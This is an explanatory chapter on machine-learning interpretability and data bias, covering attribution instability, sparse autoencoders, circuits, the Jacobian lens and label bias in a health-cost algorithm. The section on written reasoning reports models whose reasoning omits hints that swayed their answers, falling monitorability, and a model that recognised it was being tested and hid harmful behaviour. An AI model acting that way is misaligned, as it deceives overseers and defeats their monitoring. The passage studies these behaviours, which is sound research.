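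Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a short proof. They are independent researchers, and their preprint has not been through peer review. They ask three things of a ranking of features by importance. It is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher attribution in that model. It is stable if it is the same for all the models that training might produce. And it is complete if it decides every pair, which has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP. The proof runs as follows:

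1. Suppose that for two correlated features there is one good model in which $j$ has the higher attribution and another in which $k$ does.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say $j$.
3. A stable ranking keeps $j$ first for both models.
4. In the second model $k$ has the higher attribution, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

The argument is easy to check by hand, and all the weight rests on step 1. Correlation alone does not guarantee it, because the features must also be of similar importance. In data on breast cancer, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed places between models at a rate of 48%, close to the maximum of 50%. In a set of real loan records, by contrast, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.5 to 0.86 and none was unstable. (The preprint wrongly describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity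 cannot coexist. SHAP has both. The mistake does not affect the preprint's own argument.)

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on each of 77 public datasets, using a different random seed for each model. In 52 of the datasets (68%), more than a tenth of the models ranked at least one pair of correlated features in the opposite order from the rest. This happened in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

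The researchers call 68% a conservative figure, since 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. But chance can also push it up, because a dataset counts as unstable if even one pair crosses the threshold. They calculate that a pair that flips in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of doing so. A dataset with 50 such pairs would almost certainly count as unstable if the pairs were independent. These were also benchmark datasets, and one flipped pair does not make a whole ranking worthless. The survey is good evidence that the problem is common, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

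A change in the main reason given for a refusal can matter to the person affected. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications in which several kinds of income were correlated, and trained 25 models on them. Of the applicants who were refused, 43% got a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. A lender that never retrains its model would always give an applicant the same reason, but a model trained with a different random seed might have given a different one.

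Their way out is to train many models, average the attributions and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. If $\Delta$ is the true gap in importance between two features and $\sigma$ measures how much the gap varies from model to model, keeping wrong orderings to 5% takes about

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. They recommend at least 25. On simulated data, that many brought the flip rate below 1% in one experiment and to between 3% and 4% in another. For the breast cancer pair the rate was still 30%. They report no flips at all for that pair with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, and their own formula calls for about 120.

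One drawback of this method is that it produces ties, which leave the ranking incomplete. The average also describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, which may differ from what the bank's own model relies on. An applicant who wants to know why that model rejected her application needs the attributions or queries for that model.

### Uses that remain sound

A nonzero score from Integrated Gradients or the common version of SHAP, if computed exactly, proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, because both methods give a score of exactly zero to any feature the model ignores entirely. A hospital that finds such a score for the metal token on its X-rays has discovered a real dependence, but it still has to run the model without the token to learn how much difference the token makes. A score of zero would not prove that the model ignores the token, just as it did not for $x$ in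 the cubic. With the original version of SHAP, even a nonzero score does not prove that the model uses a feature, because that version can give credit to an unused copy.

Attributions are also a sound way to divide a total into parts. An insurer may want to assign each of a customer's characteristics a share of the difference between that customer's premium and the average premium, and completeness ensures that the shares add up to the difference. The shares depend on the baseline and the method, so the insurer should state both. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten such items for anyone who publishes attributions.

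For linear models, attributions show how the output responds to a change in a feature if the user divides each attribution by the feature's difference from its average. Suppose each degree of temperature adds 0.1 to the predicted risk, and a patient has a temperature of 36 where the average is 37. Her attribution for temperature is −0.1, even though a higher temperature would raise her predicted risk. Dividing −0.1 by her difference from the average, −1 degree, gives the correct slope of 0.1. For other smooth models, the gradient shows how the output responds to very small changes, but the user has to run the model to find the effect of larger ones.

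## Explanations from inside the model and from the model itself

Feature attributions relate a model's output to its inputs but do not describe the calculation in between. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain that calculation. They record the intermediate numbers, work out what they represent, and change them to see whether the output changes as expected. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace such research back to the 1980s, though most current tools are only a few years old, and most recent work concerns language models. Language models also provide a kind of explanation that takes much less work to obtain, because users can often read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

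A doctor could use either kind if it were faithful, meaning that it matched what the model computes, whether or not it sounded plausible.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The number that a neuron outputs for a particular input is its activation. Single activations are hard to interpret, partly because superposition mixes several properties of the input in the same neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate these properties again. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes it with two equations:

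$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the list of a layer's activations, $z$ is a list that is usually much longer, and $\hat{x}$ is an approximation of $x$ computed from $z$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and the $W$s and $b$s are parameters. Training makes the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ small while penalizing $z$ for having many nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each entry of $z$ then stands for one recognizable property, or feature.

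For example, the X-ray network stored a metal token ($f_1$) and a chest tube ($f_2$) in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. An autoencoder with the two features $z_1 = \max(h, 0)$ and $z_2 = \max(-h, 0)$ rebuilds $h$ exactly as $z_1 - z_2$. An X-ray with only the token gives $z = (1, 0)$, and one with only the tube gives $(0, 1)$. If both are present, they cancel to give $h = 0$, so both features are zero and the autoencoder cannot recover the information the network lost.

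The features come without names, so researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active and usually have a language model label it. These labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

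### Circuits and the experiments that test them

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. They test this by switching off parts of the network. If the circuit is sufficient, the behaviour survives when they switch off everything else, and if it is necessary, the behaviour fails when they switch off only the circuit. Switching off a neuron can mean setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on another input, and this choice can change the conclusion.

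In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on questions about capital cities with two answer options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This drop is not good evidence that the selected neurons hold knowledge about capitals, because giving them the values they had on other capital questions barely affected the answers. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model depended on. Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about Paris in particular.

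Circuits are much easier to find in networks trained with most of their parameters set to zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), trained small language models of this kind on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks at a fixed level of loss. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same training performance.

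One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head, a component that fetches information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside their circuits at its average activation, the models still did the tasks about as well. When they froze the circuits instead, performance became much worse.

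Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure. A list inside a list has to end with two closing brackets, and the model computes whether it needs one or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, a nested list with two open brackets in 10 symbols has an average of 0.2, and a plain list with one in 10 has an average of 0.1. But if the nested list grows to 50 symbols, its average falls to 0.04, and the model should misclassify it as a plain list. The researchers found that the full model did fail on long lists. This is the best argument for studying a model's insides, because the mechanism showed the researchers how the model would fail on unfamiliar inputs, which an ordinary held-out test with short lists would not have revealed.

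### Reading large commercial models

Anthropic's researchers have applied related methods to models that people use. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others as a model processed a single prompt. To make them, the researchers replaced hard-to-read parts of a language model with an approximation made of sparse features. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and when they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao and colleagues add that such circuits may partly reflect the approximation rather than the model's own mechanism.

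*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for the concepts that a model could put into words. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the model's state at one layer would affect its state at the last layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state after layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{final,t'}$ is the state after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average is over positions and 1,000 sample texts. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$, then converting the result into word scores as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words that the state tends to make the model produce now or later.

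When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although neither number appeared in the text.

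The researchers also split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping one concept's lens part for another's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, with both changes scaled to the same size. This is strong evidence that a small part of the model's state controls what it reports.

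The lens directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's state, so the lens shows only a small part of what the model computes. It also works only for concepts with a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic studied its own models, but readings for open models are also publicly available.

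### Many explanations that pass the same tests

More than one circuit can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Their main example was a network that learned the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either.

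The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then found that the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, all consistent with the activations. This gave 45,543 explanations of the network, most of them incompatible with one another.

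Searching in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network, did not help. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then checking whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 different placements in the network.

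Many explanations can fit a finite set of tests on a network, just as many functions can fit a finite set of examples. In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one.

It is unclear how far the result extends to large models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. But training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, and large models perform many tasks with the same neurons. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers leave open whether the problem persists in language models, though they think anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

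In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the standard task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven of the many settings in circuit-finding software, using only options from published work, and fixed the analysis plan before the main experiment. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and how many components took part. Mahale was thinking of the documentation duties in the EU's AI Act, under which two auditors using the same tool should reach compatible conclusions.

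They often would not. The chance that two randomly chosen combinations of settings give different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ is the number that produced statement $c$. It came to 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41% of the total, attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers. The next, with 28%, attributed it to a few components in late layers. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

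Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size:

| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 | 73.2% |
| Same measure of circuit quality | 59.4% |
| Same number of connections | 27.5% |
| Random circuits with the same number of connections | 42.3% |

At equal size, the software's circuits therefore agreed more often than random ones did, which shows that they contain some information about the model. Two auditors who choose their own settings will usually end up with circuits of different sizes, so 73.2% is the better guide to how much they would disagree. If a standard fixed the size, 27.5% would be the better guide.

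The differences between the circuits appear to affect what they do. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same examples. They agreed about 60% of the time, which is close to what chance would produce for circuits of their accuracy.

The study has one author and covers one model and one task. More than half the combinations produced no circuit, and slightly over half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four quality measures, so the exact percentages depend on an uneven sample. Mahale had planned to repeat the study on another model but had not yet done so. The contradiction between "early layers" and "late layers" is harder to dismiss, because it arose from settings that a competent analyst could defend.

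The company Goodfire showed that a language model answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but "Simba" when researchers remove a certain group of 18 neurons. Yavuz reproduced a similar effect in three smaller models with two-step questions, such as who killed the main character's father. He copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character?" into the harder one. The model then began its answer with the result of the first step in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

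A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to reverse one model's preference between the two names, and the other two models needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this difference needs further testing. The study also has a single author and covers only small models. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the models' scores and did not check the answers the models would write.

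If an engineer tells the doctor that certain neurons caused a diagnosis, the doctor can conclude that changing those neurons would have changed the diagnosis, but another engineer might truthfully name different neurons.

### Explanation tools meet distribution shift too

Interpretability tools are themselves fitted to data. A sparse autoencoder learns from activations on a collection of texts, the Jacobian lens is an average over 1,000 texts, and researchers usually look for a circuit on inputs that involve a single behaviour. A component can do one job on those inputs and a different job on others. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore try to describe single parameters over the whole training distribution.

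Kantamneni and colleagues tested how well autoencoder features work on unfamiliar data. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something about a text from a language model's activations. Some probes used the activations directly, and others used an autoencoder's features. If the features correspond to real concepts, probes that use them should perform better when the data changes. The researchers tried eight changes, including translating the text into another language and replacing the names of historical figures with those of cartoon characters. Overall, the probes that used the activations directly performed better.

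One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active for English and not active at all for French. The label seemed to fit English text, but anyone who used the feature to monitor a multilingual system would have missed most mentions of living rooms.

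The features still helped the researchers find a shortcut in a dataset of human and machine-written texts. A feature that responded to punctuation separated the two kinds quite well, which led the researchers to discover that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. A hospital would want to find this kind of shortcut in its data before training a model. But the researchers could also find the full-stop pattern by examining an ordinary classifier. They regard probing as only one test of autoencoders, and better ones may exist.

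Improving the autoencoders requires a reliable way to compare them, but Chanin's audit of six measures from the standard set of benchmarks suggests that some are unreliable. For one measure, spurious correlation removal, researchers start with a probe that has learned a misleading association, such as that all doctors are men. They then delete the features responsible and score the autoencoder by how much of the bias disappears. At some settings, the scores fell as the autoencoders received more training. On artificial data, where Chanin knew the true features, autoencoders that had recovered them better could score worse. He concluded that researchers should stop using this measure and targeted probe perturbation, another of the six.

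The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of the probing test by Kantamneni and colleagues, which uses 113 datasets. Even this measure separated variants of the same design poorly. Developers may therefore choose a new autoencoder over a better one because it did well on a noisy test.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A doctor could read this text without special tools, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, even if it looks like the explanation she asked for. Training rewards a model for likely text and good answers, and the model can produce both without accurately describing its calculation.

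In Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a hospital, the hint might be a note from another doctor who suspects pneumonia. A model could follow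 the note but justify its answer entirely by the patient's symptoms.

These models date from early 2025, and their figures should not be applied to current ones. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. When a model can solve a long problem only by writing out the steps, the text has to contain some of the real working, so it may be more informative. Developers rely on this when they monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Such monitoring does not necessarily become more reliable with newer models. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

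Reading a model's internal state sometimes reveals what its written output leaves out. In Anthropic's safety tests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model appeared to recognize that it was being tested, and deleting those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had been hidden. But the lens does not detect everything, so the absence of a worrying word does not show that the model is safe.

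### Whether full understanding is attainable

Optimists have a good practical argument. Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study a network can record every activation exactly and repeat any experiment as often as they like. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging their sparse networks without adding nonzero parameters made them more capable and easier to read. They also have preliminary results from "bridges", which translate between the activations of an ordinary network and those of a sparse one, so that researchers could study the sparse network instead of the ordinary one. The Jacobian lens already works on large commercial models, though only for part of what they compute.

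Sceptics can also cite this paper. Gao and colleagues call sparse networks extremely inefficient to train and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have not yet kept the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each circuit by hand, and the tasks were chosen because their circuits looked simple. At that rate, interpreting a million behaviours would take about 4,000 working years. Software would have to do nearly all of this work, and the mislabelled Italian feature shows that unchecked labels can be wrong.

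A deeper objection is that there may be no single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Yet few people would say that physicists do not understand mechanics. The results on XOR are strong evidence against full understanding in the sense of one complete and unique account of a network, but several accounts may serve equally well if full understanding means being able to predict and change what the network does.

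Prediction is the more useful standard for a hospital, provided that it extends to patients and scanners unlike those used to find the explanation. Developers can test this by using an explanation to predict the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs and then running the model on them, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. Two explanations may lead to the same predictions for every familiar X-ray but different ones for images from a new scanner. Running the model on a few of those images can then show which explanation to discard.

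## How flaws in training data become biased predictions

A model trained on wrong labels can learn the wrong thing, and an explanation can match exactly what the model computes without correcting this. Unlike distribution shift, flaws in the data cause errors even on patients similar to those in the training data, and they often affect the test data just as much. Developers can easily correct some of these flaws once they know about them. But even with perfect records, two common standards of fairness would still conflict.

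### Three meanings of "bias"

Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is too high or too low on average. In "inductive bias", the word means only a learning method's preference among models that fit the data equally well. In everyday and legal language, bias means unfair treatment of a group of people.

A thermometer that reads half a degree too high for everyone is statistically biased but is not unfair to anyone. Conversely, if a model predicted without statistical error whom a company's managers would have hired, its predictions would be as unfair as the managers' own choices.

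Whether a dataset is biased depends on the model's purpose. The managers' decisions are unbiased data for a historian who wants to predict what the managers did, but biased data for a company that wants to find the best applicants.

### Four kinds of flaw

Some training data underrepresent certain groups of people. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* describes an app that collected reports of potholes from residents' smartphones. People in lower-income neighbourhoods were less likely to own a smartphone, so the app recorded too few of the potholes there. Early collections of face photographs likewise included too few people with darker skin. According to the magazine Prospect, models do better on darker faces once developers give them better data.

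Other data include the right people but measure the wrong thing. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the term "label bias" for cases where developers train a model on a biased stand-in for the outcome they care about. The inputs can have the same problem. In one model of stroke risk, the useful predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None is relevant to strokes, but all are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care.

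Labels can also be wrong at random, as when a clerk types 1 instead of 0, but these errors mostly average out in a large dataset.

Finally, even accurate data can lead to biased predictions if it records an unjust past. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. According to *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020), the tool penalized résumés that contained the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of women's colleges.

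However, a difference between groups is not always a flaw. Hospital records show far more breast cancer in women than in men, and a model that ignored this would be worse for both. *AI biases as asymmetries* therefore lists inequality without unfairness as a separate category.

### Why the held-out test misses systematic flaws

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in some group have pneumonia, but radiologists missed 30 of them. The hospital's labels therefore show 70 cases, in both the training and test data. One model reproduces these labels exactly, and another finds all 100 cases.

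| | Copies the radiologists | Finds every case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hospital's labels | 100% | 97% |
| Patients with pneumonia it misses | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The test counts the 30 extra cases as false alarms, so a hospital that trusts it will choose the worse model. A larger test set from the same archive would only make the hospital more confident in that choice. Amazon's tool had the same problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Implementation Challenge*, it did extremely well on the available data because those data contained the hiring pattern it had learned.

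Random errors are much less harmful here. If a clerk flips 10% of the labels regardless of the patient, a model with a true error rate of 5% will appear to have a rate of 14%, and a model with a true rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of 18%. Both models look worse than they are, but the better one still ranks higher.

Gaps in sampling fall between these cases. If a group makes up 2% of a test set of 2,000 patients, the hospital can work out the error rate for those 40 people, provided it recorded who belongs to the group. An error rate of 10% would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. If the group is missing altogether, the hospital can't estimate its error rate from the test.

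### Predicting cost instead of illness

A well-documented case of label bias comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Because places are expensive, hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find the patients who need help most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

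*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, using its inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

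At the score threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. This gap arose even though the software did not use race as an input.

The bias came from the label, because the developers had trained the model to predict how much a patient would cost the following year. It did this well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. As possible causes of the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and time off work, and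 to research on discrimination and mistrust in medicine.

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the next two candidates were equally ill. The simulation never brought in sicker White patients from below the threshold, and it used patients' recorded illnesses, which a model would have to predict. The 46.5% figure therefore measures the size of the disparity rather than the share a corrected model is likely to reach.

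The researchers' second experiment is a better guide to what developers can achieve. They trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
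| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. The change also made the model better at finding sick patients but somewhat worse at finding expensive ones, which matters to an insurer trying to save money.

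Doctors did little to correct the bias in the scores. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked the same number at random from each score band. The researchers credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients predicted to have the most illnesses within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

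The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Since health records that were already available fixed most of the problem, this limit came from a lack of care in choosing the label. Finding the problem required people who could compare the scores with something other than the label.

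### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Researchers compare models on public test sets and often treat the labels as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten of the most popular test sets. A trained model flagged labels that disagreed with its predictions, and five online workers then reviewed each flagged example (only a sample for the two largest test sets). The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

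By this count, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. For ImageNet it was 5.8%. Experts later examined a sample of ImageNet pictures that the model had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. In more than half of these additional cases, the picture had more than one correct label, which is less serious than labeling a tiger as a cheetah.

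The errors had little effect on the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but they greatly changed the ranking on the 1,428 pictures for which the workers agreed on a better label. On those pictures, NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes. They found that most of the errors were systematic, and the result is what one would expect if a network had learned to copy the labellers. But they did not establish the cause. They also used a ResNet-50 to flag the pictures and propose the new labels, which may have favoured networks of the same family on this subset.

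Wrong labels change how models rank only when they are common. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if pictures with wrong but correctable labels made up 9% of the ImageNet test set instead of 2.9%. Many organizations have noisier data than ImageNet, so they could choose the wrong model without knowing it. They could check by relabelling only the test set, which costs much less than relabelling all their data.

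### What training adds to the flaws

Decisions based on a model can be more biased than the data it was trained on. Suppose managers hired 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, and a model learns these rates from résumés that reveal an applicant's sex. If the company hires every applicant whose predicted chance of being hired is above 50%, it will hire all the men and none of the women. The model's estimates match the past hiring rates, but the cut-off widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100.

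Biased training data can also produce predictions biased in the opposite direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses a model trained on the later job performance of people hired by managers who discriminate when hiring. If White applicants need an interview score of 5 and Black applicants need a 7, the Black employees will perform better on average, and a model without access to the interview scores will therefore favour Black applicants. The effect depends on how the discrimination enters the data. If the managers also gave Black employees unfairly low performance ratings, the model would learn from those too.

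Even random noise in the inputs can affect groups differently. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) gives an example in which one group has a true average of 1 and another, twice as large, has a true average of 4. Everybody's measurement is equally noisy. A linear model allows for the noise by pulling its predictions about a quarter of the way towards the overall average of 3, so its predictions are about 0.5 too high on average for the smaller group and about 0.25 too low for the larger one.

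### Splitting an error gap into three parts

When a model makes more errors for one group than another, developers need to know whether more data would help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, answer this by splitting the expected error for each group $a$ into three parts:

$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$$

The noise $N_a$ is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available inputs. To define the other two, imagine training the model many times on different samples of the same size and averaging its predictions. The bias $B_a$, in the statistical sense, is how far this average prediction is from the best possible one. The variance $V_a$ is how much the individual models scatter around their average. The gap between two groups is then

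$$\big|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\big|$$

The parts simply add up when the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, the parts must be weighted before they are added, because scatter sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay, using records of 4,000 patients from group A and 200 from group B. Assume the variance for each group is 400 divided by its number of patients.

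| Part of the squared error | Group A | Group B | Gap | Gap with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bias | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.1 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Collecting ten times as much data would remove most of the gap in variance but leave the gaps in bias and noise unchanged. It would also be wasteful, since adding 3,800 patients from group B alone would make the two variances equal. The hospital needs a more flexible type of model to reduce the gap in bias, and it has to measure something new about its patients, such as whether they have someone to look after them at home, to reduce the gap in noise.

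Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal errors for both unless it gets additional information or adds bias or variance. The hospital in the table could equalize the errors today by making its predictions for group A worse, but this would not help anyone in group B.

The researchers applied the method to real data, using a model that predicts whether people earn over $50,000. The gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model missed fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The researchers estimated that some gap would remain even with unlimited data. The gap was largest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The recorded variables may explain men's pay in these jobs better than women's, and more detailed job categories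 might help.

In a second experiment, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. White patients, the largest group, did not have the lowest error rate. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates but almost the same death rates (10.9% and 10.3%), so group size and death rates alone cannot explain the gaps. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

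*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers can estimate variance by retraining the model, but often cannot estimate noise or bias directly because they cannot observe the best possible prediction. Chen and colleagues also leave biased labels out of their analysis. If radiologists overlook pneumonia in one group and the model learns to do the same, noise, bias and variance could all look small for that group.

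### Whether bias is a data problem

The slogan "bias is a data problem" suggests that learning methods are neutral and that better data would fix bias. The study of health costs supports this view, because the researchers removed much of the disparity by changing the label while keeping the same training method. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* also reports that unfairness is much more likely to come from data than from algorithms.

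Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, rejects the idea that a model merely reflects its dataset. She argues that design choices also determine how much harm a model does, and that changing them can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. *Bias in the Machine?* restates her argument that fixing bias through data requires developers to know in advance which attributes are linked to harm and to label them completely. Few organizations can do this, and the law sometimes limits which attributes they may record.

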